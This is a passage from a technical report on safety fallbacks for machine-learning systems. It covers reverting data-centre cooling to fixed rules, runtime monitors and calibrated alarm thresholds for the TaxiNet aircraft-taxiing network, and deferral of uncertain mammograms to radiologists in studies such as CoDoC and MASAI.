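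In the experiments, the rules never went unused for long because they ran every other day. An operator could get much of the same benefit by running the rules one day a month. Where the learned controller saves 13%, this would reduce the average saving to about 12.6%. The monthly run would show whether the rules still worked and provide a current baseline for measuring the savings. It would also give staff some practice, since their skills can fade without use, as the section on Air France 447 explains.

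Even well-maintained rules may cool servers less well than the learned controller. In simulations of liquid-cooled servers, *LC-Opt* (2025) found that rules based on an industry standard sent too much coolant to idle groups of servers and let temperatures go outside the permitted range. But *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites earlier work in which fixed rules outperformed a controller that plans ahead with a model of the building, once the model's uncertainty exceeded about 67%.

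Returning to fixed rules does little harm only while the rules can cool the whole load. Phaidra's fictional operator reports adding load at some sites after AI control had reduced the energy needed for cooling. If nobody checked that the rules could handle the extra heat, returning to them could overheat the servers.

It is harder to assume that fixed rules will keep servers cool in newer data centres. Most of Meta's newest AI sites use liquid cooling, which allows more processors in each rack, and densely packed processors heat up faster when cooling falls short. In 2026 Phaidra announced work with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital on AI agents for liquid cooling. Its earlier diary also describes new sites where a learned controller starts after only several weeks of data from equipment tests, so the fixed rules there would have no long record of working.

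## Aircraft taxiing by camera: detecting unfamiliar input in time

The fallbacks in the earlier sections rely on measurements that engineers can usually trust, such as an aircraft's altitude or the temperature of cooling water. When a neural network extracts the measurement from a camera image, the runtime monitor must also check whether the network's output is reliable. Researchers often study this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing for steering aircraft along taxiways and runways.

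### How TaxiNet steers an aircraft

TaxiNet estimates two numbers from each image taken by a camera on the aircraft's right wing. The cross-track error p is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

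A simple controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle φ. *SAVER* (2024), which tests TaxiNet with a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s, gives the rule as

**φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ**

If the aircraft is 5 m to one side of the centreline and points 10° away from it, the steering angle is about −8°, which turns the aircraft back. The controller's only information about the aircraft's position comes from the network's estimates. If the network's estimate of p is always 3 m too high, the controller steers straight ahead only when the aircraft is 3 m off the centreline on the side where p is negative, so the aircraft settles there.

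*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that changes in light or weather and camera faults can cause such errors. In *SAVER*'s test, the aircraft started 5 m from the centreline and had 100 m to return to within 1 m of it. With random noise in the images, it could not do so with 90% likelihood.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong estimates

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution input, but safety depends on whether the network's estimate is wrong. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traced one failure to a runway marking. From certain starting positions, the network's estimates led the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. Runway markings are ordinary, so a monitor that looks for unusual scenes could easily accept such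 an image.

Unfamiliar input can also be harmless. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that adding a tyre mark to the simulated runway had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. A monitor that stopped the aircraft because of the mark would have raised a false alarm.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would therefore still make both of a monitor's errors:

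| | Estimate accurate enough | Estimate too far off |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | Correct silence | Miss |
| Unfamiliar image | False alarm | Correct alarm |

### Detection methods

Softmax confidence is the simplest signal, and it applies to classifiers, networks that choose among fixed categories. A classifier gives each category k a score z_k, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

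**p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)**

TaxiNet estimates distances, but *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* treats it as a classifier by dividing the positions into categories. The softmax function converts the network's scores for these categories into shares that add up to 100%, and the largest share is the network's confidence. If the scores for "left", "centre" and "right" are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in "left" is 94%. The monitor triggers when the confidence falls below a threshold.

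The shares must add up to 100% even if the image shows no taxiway, so confidence can be high on meaningless input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that classified the relationship between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy. When the monitor's threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar examples, it also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two unfamiliar datasets.

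An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, like the ten in the Trane cooling experiments. The monitor triggers if their estimates differ widely. For classifiers, engineers can separate disagreement from ordinary ambiguity using entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the categories:

**entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement**

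Suppose two networks choose between "left" and "right". If both give each side 50%, the entropy of their average prediction is 1 bit, and so is the average of their entropies. The difference, which measures disagreement, is zero. Both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one network gives "left" 100% and the other gives "right" 100%, the average prediction is still 50% each, but each network's own entropy is zero. The disagreement is then 1 bit, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

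More training data of the same kind may make an ensemble worse at detection, because the networks come to agree even on input unlike anything in the data. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which represents uncertainty about the values in a network's last layer, became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

Distance in feature space uses the network's internal description of an image. The layers before the output reduce the image x to a list of numbers, its features e(x). The monitor measures how far these features lie from those of the training images, usually by the Mahalanobis distance:

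**d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)**

Here μ_c is the average of the features in category c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. The formula measures the distance to the nearest category, giving less weight to features that vary a lot. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 3 in the first adds 3² = 9 to the distance, but a deviation of 10 in the second adds only 1.

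This method fails when the network has not learned the features that make an input unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A randomly chosen dog image had a larger distance than a randomly chosen familiar image only about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

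Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The monitor compares the original image x with the rebuilt image x̂:

**a(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²**

An autoencoder trained on images from clear mornings should rebuild a snowy runway badly, which gives a high score. But the score measures how much of the picture has changed, whether or not the change affects steering. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. If the autoencoder is wrong by 0.5 on each of the 50 pixels in a runway marking, the score rises by 50 × 0.5² = 12.5. If light haze makes it wrong by 0.1 on every pixel, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. The haze raises the score eight times as much, even if only the marking causes TaxiNet to make an error.

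Consistency checks compare the network's estimates with physics or with other sensors. If the aircraft moves at speed v, its cross-track error should change by about v sin θ × Δt in a time Δt, so the monitor can calculate

**r = |p_new − (p_old + v sin θ × Δt)|**

At 5 m/s, an aircraft cannot move more than 0.5 m in a tenth of a second. If the estimated position jumps by 2 m in that time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, even if the images look familiar. A constant error of 3 m passes this check, because the estimates still change by the distance the aircraft moves. A second position sensor could reveal this error if it is accurate enough and does not fail in the same conditions as the camera.

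### Setting the alarm threshold

All five methods produce a number, so engineers must still decide how high or low it should be before the monitor triggers. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using recorded examples, in a way that limits how often one kind of error occurs. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use it to limit misses. Their procedure amounts to five steps:

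1. Decide how large an error in the network's estimate counts as a fault.
2. Record trial runs in the expected conditions, along with the aircraft's true position.
3. In each run that contains a fault, note the monitor's score when the first fault occurs.
4. Choose the share of faults that the monitor may miss.
5. Set the threshold so that a new fault has at most that chance of scoring below it.

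Suppose nine runs contain faults, with scores of 0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.90, and the engineers accept a miss rate of 20%. They set the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.38. If the next fault comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is below 0.38, which means it ranks lowest or second-lowest. The probability of that is 2/10.

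A threshold of 0.31 would reduce the miss rate to 10%. With only nine faults, the engineers cannot set a lower limit unless the monitor triggers all the time. For a limit of 5%, they would need at least 19 faults, so that a new fault has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest.

Sinha and colleagues prove a general limit for n recorded faults and a chosen miss rate δ:

**miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D**

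The middle term allows for rounding, which the example avoids because 20% of ten places is a whole number. D measures how much the faults in service differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is zero if the conditions and the aircraft's controller are the same as in the trials. If D is 0.3, the limit rises by 30 percentage points. Engineers generally cannot calculate D for conditions they have not recorded, so the guarantee is weakest for the unexpected conditions that people most want to detect.

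The limit is also an average over all faults. If one fault in ten occurs in snow, the monitor could miss every fault in snow and still have a miss rate of only 10%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms either. If 3% of ordinary images score 0.38 or more and the camera takes ten images a second, the monitor will raise a false alarm about once every three seconds on average. A better detection method separates the scores of faulty and sound estimates more clearly, so it produces fewer false alarms at the same miss rate.

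### Keeping a safe stop within reach

An alarm helps only if the aircraft can still respond safely without its camera. Sinha and colleagues' system therefore plans the fallback before any alarm. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

At every step, the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan may use only measurements that remain reliable when the network fails, here the aircraft's speed. It must keep the aircraft on the runway for any position error up to a stated bound, and end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the aircraft can stay safe without the camera, such as standing still on the runway. The recovery set is a stricter version of the recoverable states in the section on fighter aircraft. If the monitor triggers at the next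 step, the aircraft follows the rest of the stored fallback plan.

The error bound in the taxiing experiment was 1.3 m for position and 7° for heading, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. A simplified calculation shows how this restricts normal driving. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and keeps its direction while braking. It needs 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 m to stop. If it appears to be heading straight but is actually 7° off, it drifts 12.5 × sin 7° ≈ 1.5 m sideways in that distance. Adding the possible position error of 1.3 m gives 2.8 m, so the aircraft must appear to be within 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 m of the centreline.

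At 10 m/s, the aircraft takes 50 m to brake and drifts 6.1 m sideways. It could leave the permitted strip even if it started on the centreline, so the controller would have to slow it down while the camera was still working.

Sinha and colleagues tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

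For the full system, the monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the threshold with 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed within the calculated limit at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted strip. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have failed without it.

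In the remaining runs, the aircraft stopped although it would have stayed on the runway. The network's error may have exceeded the bound in some of them, but not for long enough, or not in the right direction, to take the aircraft off the runway. The test conditions came from the same range as the calibration runs, so the results confirm the guarantee where D is zero but do not show how well the monitor would detect something new, such as smoke. The system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the run.

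Planning for the fallback also matters when stopping is dangerous. In another simulation, a drone crossing a road had to land if its vision failed. Sinha and colleagues' controller kept a landing area on one side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it could reach the other side. Another controller looked for a landing plan only after the vision failed, and the drone came down on the road.

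### A fast alarm and a slower assessment

A system that braked for every unfamiliar object would be hard to use. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast detector to flag unfamiliar objects and a slower language model to judge whether they are dangerous. They tested this system, called AESOP, mainly on drones.

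An object detector first describes the scene in words. A small language model then converts the description into an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The fast detector compares this with stored embeddings e_i from normal flights. In its simplest form, the score is

**s = −max_i cos(e, e_i)**

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is high if nothing in the stored flights resembles the present scene. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of normal scenes would exceed it.

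An alarm starts the slower assessment. A large language model receives the scene description and either lets the drone continue or selects a fallback. Until the model answers, the controller keeps the drone on a course from which it can still reach every available fallback, which usually means slowing down. A false alarm causes a short delay rather than an aborted flight, so k in the decision rule is small.

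In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing site, the model chose an alternative site. When drones occupied both sites, it sent the drone to hover in a holding zone.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. The 2023 method, which does not account for the language model's delay, succeeded in 23%, and a controller that planned a recovery only after identifying a danger succeeded in 15%.

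These figures do not measure whether the language model chose correctly. In a separate test with written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, it called for a fallback in only 65% of the dangerous cases.

Reasoning takes time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but the measured times were longer:

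| Step | Average time | Distance covered at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detection, including the scene description | 0.05 s | 0.1 m |
| Answer time assumed in the simulation | 1.5 s | 3.75 m |
| GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning | 3.1 s | 7.8 m |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 18.9 s | 47 m |

The distances are based on the simulated drone's average speed. Newer models may answer faster than these did in 2024, but AESOP's guarantee depends on the longest possible delay, including network delay. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do if the answer comes too late.

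They also compared detectors on simulated drives with dangerous anomalies, such as a stop sign on a billboard. A Mahalanobis detector caught 40% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 13% of normal scenes. A detector using embeddings from the language model Mistral caught 95% and raised false alarms on 5%, but for this test they gave Mistral perfect descriptions of the objects in each scene.

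A detector based on CLIP, a model that creates embeddings directly from images, caught 86% with a 5% false-alarm rate. When the stored drives no longer included the test routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57% because the detector flagged new scenery as well as dangerous objects. An airport that installs such a detector would need recordings of normal taxiing on its own taxiways.

### When detection is possible at all

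A detector learns from familiar data but has to recognise data it has never received. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine when this is mathematically possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible result, in every situation from a stated set, as its familiar training data increase:

**E[R(A(S)) − inf_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0**

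S is a training set of n familiar examples, A(S) is the classifier the algorithm produces from S, and R is the classifier's expected loss, which counts both undetected unfamiliar inputs and mistakes on familiar ones. inf_h R(h) is the lowest loss any available classifier could achieve.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in every possible situation. One obstacle is overlap, where the same image could be familiar or unfamiliar. For example, suppose hazy images make up 1% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 95% of the hazy images are familiar, so the detector should accept them. If one image in ten is unfamiliar, only about 15% of the hazy images are familiar, so the detector should reject them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine which choice is right.

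Removing the overlap is not enough, because a finite set of familiar examples may not show where the familiar region ends. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors, and again find cases in which learning is impossible. Both papers also identify conditions that make learning possible. Detection can work for images that differ clearly from the training data in content and style, but Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

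Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that nobody has to know in advance how much training data the algorithm will need. Detection is then possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance τ apart. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. In taxiing, however, fog and rain thicken gradually, so there may be no such gap between harmless and blinding weather.

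Li and colleagues object to the usual methods themselves, arguing that a high feature distance or low confidence does not mean that an input comes from a different source. Across 14 image classifiers, monitors based on confidence and similar scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Confidence also fell on ordinary photographs that showed several objects, where more than one answer was correct.

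Detection of unfamiliar images improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that a real monitor would not have. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier scored more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of images. No monitor that uses only those features could remove this error.

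The common remedies do not solve the problem either. Adding an "anything else" category works if the unfamiliar examples in training resemble those in service. In one test, a network trained with cups in that category also recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters, which resembled porcupines, one of its familiar categories. Training a network to be uncertain on unusual images improved detection in most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A taxiing network trained this way might detect snow better but steer less accurately in drizzle.

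Generative models, which learn how likely each image is among the training data, have a similar weakness. An image can be rare in the training data without being more likely to come from elsewhere. In one test by Li and colleagues, such a model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as they made it fit the familiar data less well.

Calibrating the monitor on actual faults, as in the 2023 taxiing system, avoids part of this objection. The threshold then depends on when the network's estimates are too far off, so an unfamiliar image does not count as a fault by itself. But engineers must produce the faults beforehand, which means anticipating the rain, snow or darkness that will cause them. Li and colleagues suggest that when engineers can anticipate a condition, it is often better to make the network handle it than to flag the input.

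Engineers therefore still need checks that do not depend on recognising every kind of unfamiliar image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its inputs are inconsistent or its uncertainty is too high. TaxiNet would then send the controller a warning instead of a precise but unreliable position, early enough for the aircraft to stop on the runway.

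## Breast screening: passing uncertain cases to a radiologist

In breast screening, the fallback is to defer uncertain cases, one at a time, to a radiologist who already reads similar images. A mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, can wait minutes or days for this review, whereas an aircraft that loses its camera has seconds to respond.

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, with a consensus conference or a third opinion if needed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer, and that programmes are short of radiologists. A model that handled the clear cases would save much of this work, but it would need a rule for deciding which cases are clear.

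### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct answers, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In a rejection, the model gives no answer and leaves the case to someone else.

The best-known form of the rule dates from 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the most probable diagnosis has probability m, given the image, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − m, which is the chance of error. Rejecting costs c whatever the diagnosis. The model should therefore reject the case when

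**1 − m > c**

Choosing the option with the lower loss in each case also minimizes the total loss. This is the decision rule from the first section, with a constant c in place of r + k/L.

With two possible diagnoses and c = 0.2, the model answers "cancer" if the probability of cancer is above 80%, "no cancer" if it is below 20%, and rejects the case otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the answer is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so a model can learn the boundaries without estimating every probability exactly. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never rejects, because the more probable of two diagnoses is wrong at most half the time.

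In screening, missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman for further tests. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed cancer, 1 to an unnecessary recall, and 0.2 to a radiologist's reading. If q is the probability that a woman has cancer, clearing her has an expected loss of 100q and recalling her has an expected loss of 1 − q. The model should then clear her by itself only if q is below 0.2%, and recall her by itself only if q is above 80%.

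Such a low limit requires very accurate estimates. If the model estimates a woman's risk at 0.1% when it is really 0.4%, she misses a radiologist's reading that she should have had. Chow's derivation assumes that the probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes.

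### Keeping fewer cases to make fewer errors

Engineers can also start from the share of cases that people have time to handle. In selective classification, they limit how many cases the model may reject, and it rejects those where it is least confident. Take 1,000 cases: 700 with a 1% chance of error, 200 with 5%, 70 with 20% and 30 with 40%. The model rejects the riskiest group first:

| Cases rejected | Cases kept | Expected errors among those kept | Error rate | Total cost if c = 0.1 |
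|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 43 | 4.3% | 43 |
| 30 | 970 | 31 | 3.2% | 34 |
| 100 | 900 | 17 | 1.9% | 27 |
| 300 | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 37 |

The first 30 rejections prevent 12 errors, but the last 200 prevent only 10. Chow expressed this as a general relation between E, the share of all cases that the model gets wrong, and R, the share that it rejects:

**dE = −c dR**

Cases at the threshold have a chance of error of c, so rejecting slightly more cases removes an average of c errors per extra case. As the threshold falls, each further rejection removes fewer errors on average, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes as diminishing returns. In the example, Chow's rule with c = 0.1 rejects the 100 cases with a chance of error above 10%, which gives the lowest total cost in the table.

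The table counts every rejection as costing 0.1, however well or badly the radiologist then reads the image.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a method called learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty for passing on a case with one based on the errors of the person who receives it. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor because the model is uncertain about them. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide instead.

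Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule when all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free. The system should defer when

**max_y P(y | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)**

The left side is the probability of the model's best answer for image x, and the right side is the probability that the expert answers correctly. Madras and colleagues prove that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same for every input.

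The two rules can make opposite choices. Suppose there are 100 mammograms of type A and 100 of type B, and Chow's rule uses c = 10%:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of error | 15% | 8% |
| Radiologist's chance of error | 25% | 2% |
| Chow's rule | Defer | Keep |
| Learning to defer | Keep | Defer |

Chow's rule leads to 33 errors, 25 by the radiologist and 8 by the model. That is more than if the model decided every case (23) or the radiologist did (27). Learning to defer leads to 17 errors, 15 by the model and 2 by the radiologist. It would pass on the same cases even if each reading by the radiologist counted as 0.01 errors. The model would still decide the cases where its error rate is 15%, because the radiologist's is 25% and the reading adds 1%. The radiologist would still decide the cases where the model's error rate is 8%, because the radiologist's is 2%, or 3%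 with the reading included.

To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as one more category in the model's output. Each training example contains the image, the correct answer y and the expert's answer. If s_y is the share the model gives to the correct answer and s_d the share it gives to deferring, training minimizes

**−log s_y − [expert was right] × log s_d**

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Giving a larger share to the correct answer therefore always lowers the loss, but giving a larger share to deferring lowers it only on examples that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this loss produces the rule above.

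Training both parts together also lets the model specialise. For example, a simple model might be able to draw only a straight line between two diagnoses, while an expert is perfect on the larger of two patient groups. If the model learns to diagnose both groups, its line will probably fit neither. If it learns to pass the larger group to the expert, it can draw a good line for the smaller one.

### CoDoC

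Hospitals can rarely retrain a diagnostic model in this way, since they often buy it as a fixed product. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the preprint, describe how it learns from past cases:

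1. The diagnostic model gives each image a score between 0 and 1.
2. CoDoC combines the score with the clinician's recorded opinion and the confirmed diagnosis.
3. It estimates, for each score, whether the model or the clinician is more accurate. A setting determines how much weight finding disease has compared with avoiding false alarms.
4. It smooths these estimates, because a small set of past cases contains few cancers and many different thresholds would fit them equally well.
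5. It marks the range of scores where clinicians do better, usually in the middle, and defers new cases that fall within it.

For UK breast screening, CoDoC learned its deferral range from 12,169 cases, 243 of them with cancer. The test used records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

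| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to avoid false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred cases went to double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without finding fewer cancers, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women. Readings per case fell by two-thirds, from 2.1 to 0.7.

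The setting that found more cancers would also have wrongly recalled about 10 more healthy women per 1,000 than double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse because their statistical test allowed a margin of five percentage points.

Deferral did not always help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial systems that select people for tuberculosis tests. The other two systems were already much better than the radiologists, and deferral barely improved their results even when the researchers fitted the deferral rule directly to the test cases. A hospital could run the same analysis on its own records before adopting deferral.

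All these results are retrospective. The clinicians had given their opinions years earlier, in ordinary practice, and no radiologist received a case that CoDoC had deferred. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical".

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious arrangement. An AI system called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also use the system to help detect suspicious findings.

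Unlike CoDoC, Transpara never clears a woman by itself. In MASAI, whether an examination gets a second radiologist depends on risk, not on uncertainty. An examination that the model is almost certain shows cancer therefore gets a second radiologist, whereas under Chow's rule the model would decide alone.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,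 an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The position paper also reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. If double reading takes two readings, this leaves about 1.12 readings per examination.

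Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new method. This shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that it was better.

AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening or later, or might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI support (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues report this only descriptively.

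The women in the AI group received both triage to one or two readers and detection support, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. The triage may therefore have contributed little to finding the extra cancers.

A low score can also be wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied Transpara to past examinations from Norway. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the examinations of more than half of the women with interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers, so the update helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

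### How people respond to a deferral

CoDoC's results depend on radiologists reading deferred cases as accurately as they read the same images before. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Participants decided whether each photograph contained an animal, which could be distant or camouflaged.

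Each participant judged 80 pictures, all of which a model had deferred. For 20 pictures, participants received no message about the model. For the others, they learned that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. They did significantly better when they learned only that the model had deferred.

The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the model's predictions were right half the time, so anyone who relied on them would have done badly. In practice, predictions on deferred cases also tend to be unreliable, which is why the model defers them. Knowing that a picture was difficult may have led people to look more carefully, but the experiment did not measure this.

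*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) compared clinicians' decisions without AI, with AI that always gave a prediction, and with AI that withheld potentially harmful predictions. Withholding predictions partly prevented the loss of accuracy that wrong predictions caused. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more conditions and undertreated patients. This effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

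When CoDoC was set to avoid false positives, its sensitivity was 0.7 percentage points higher than that of double reading, or about three of the 414 cancers. If radiologists missed just three more cancers because they knew that the model had deferred, this gain would disappear, though the reduction in workload would remain.

MASAI does not depend on the same assumption, because its radiologists worked with the AI during the trial, so the results already include any effect of the scores on their judgement. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, prevented such effects on the initial readings. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent it to the consensus conference even if neither had selected it. Using two radiologists for every examination gives up the saving from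 single reading.

### Differences between groups

Rejecting uncertain cases can improve a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) examines how this happens. A model may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Where the pattern is misleading, the model can be confidently wrong, so it keeps cases it should reject.

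Suppose that a pattern works for a group of 900 patients but often misleads the model about another 100:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when the model decides every case | 36 of 900 (4%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |
| Errors when it rejects uncertain cases | 8 of 800 (1%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 23 of 860 (2.7%) |

The overall error rate falls by half, but the gap between the groups grows from 16 to 24 percentage points. Someone who checked only the overall rate would conclude that rejection was working well.

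*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of computer vision methods, explains that the model's accuracy before it rejects anything strongly indicates how large the gap will become. Jones and colleagues found that rejection can work well if this accuracy is equal across groups. They trained such models with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst-off group's error rather than the average error. Developers generally need to know each training example's group to use this method.

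These error rates cover only the cases that the model keeps, but the result for each group also depends on the person who decides the rest. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. In their simulations, which included biased and inconsistent decision-makers, learning to defer made the whole system fairer and more accurate.

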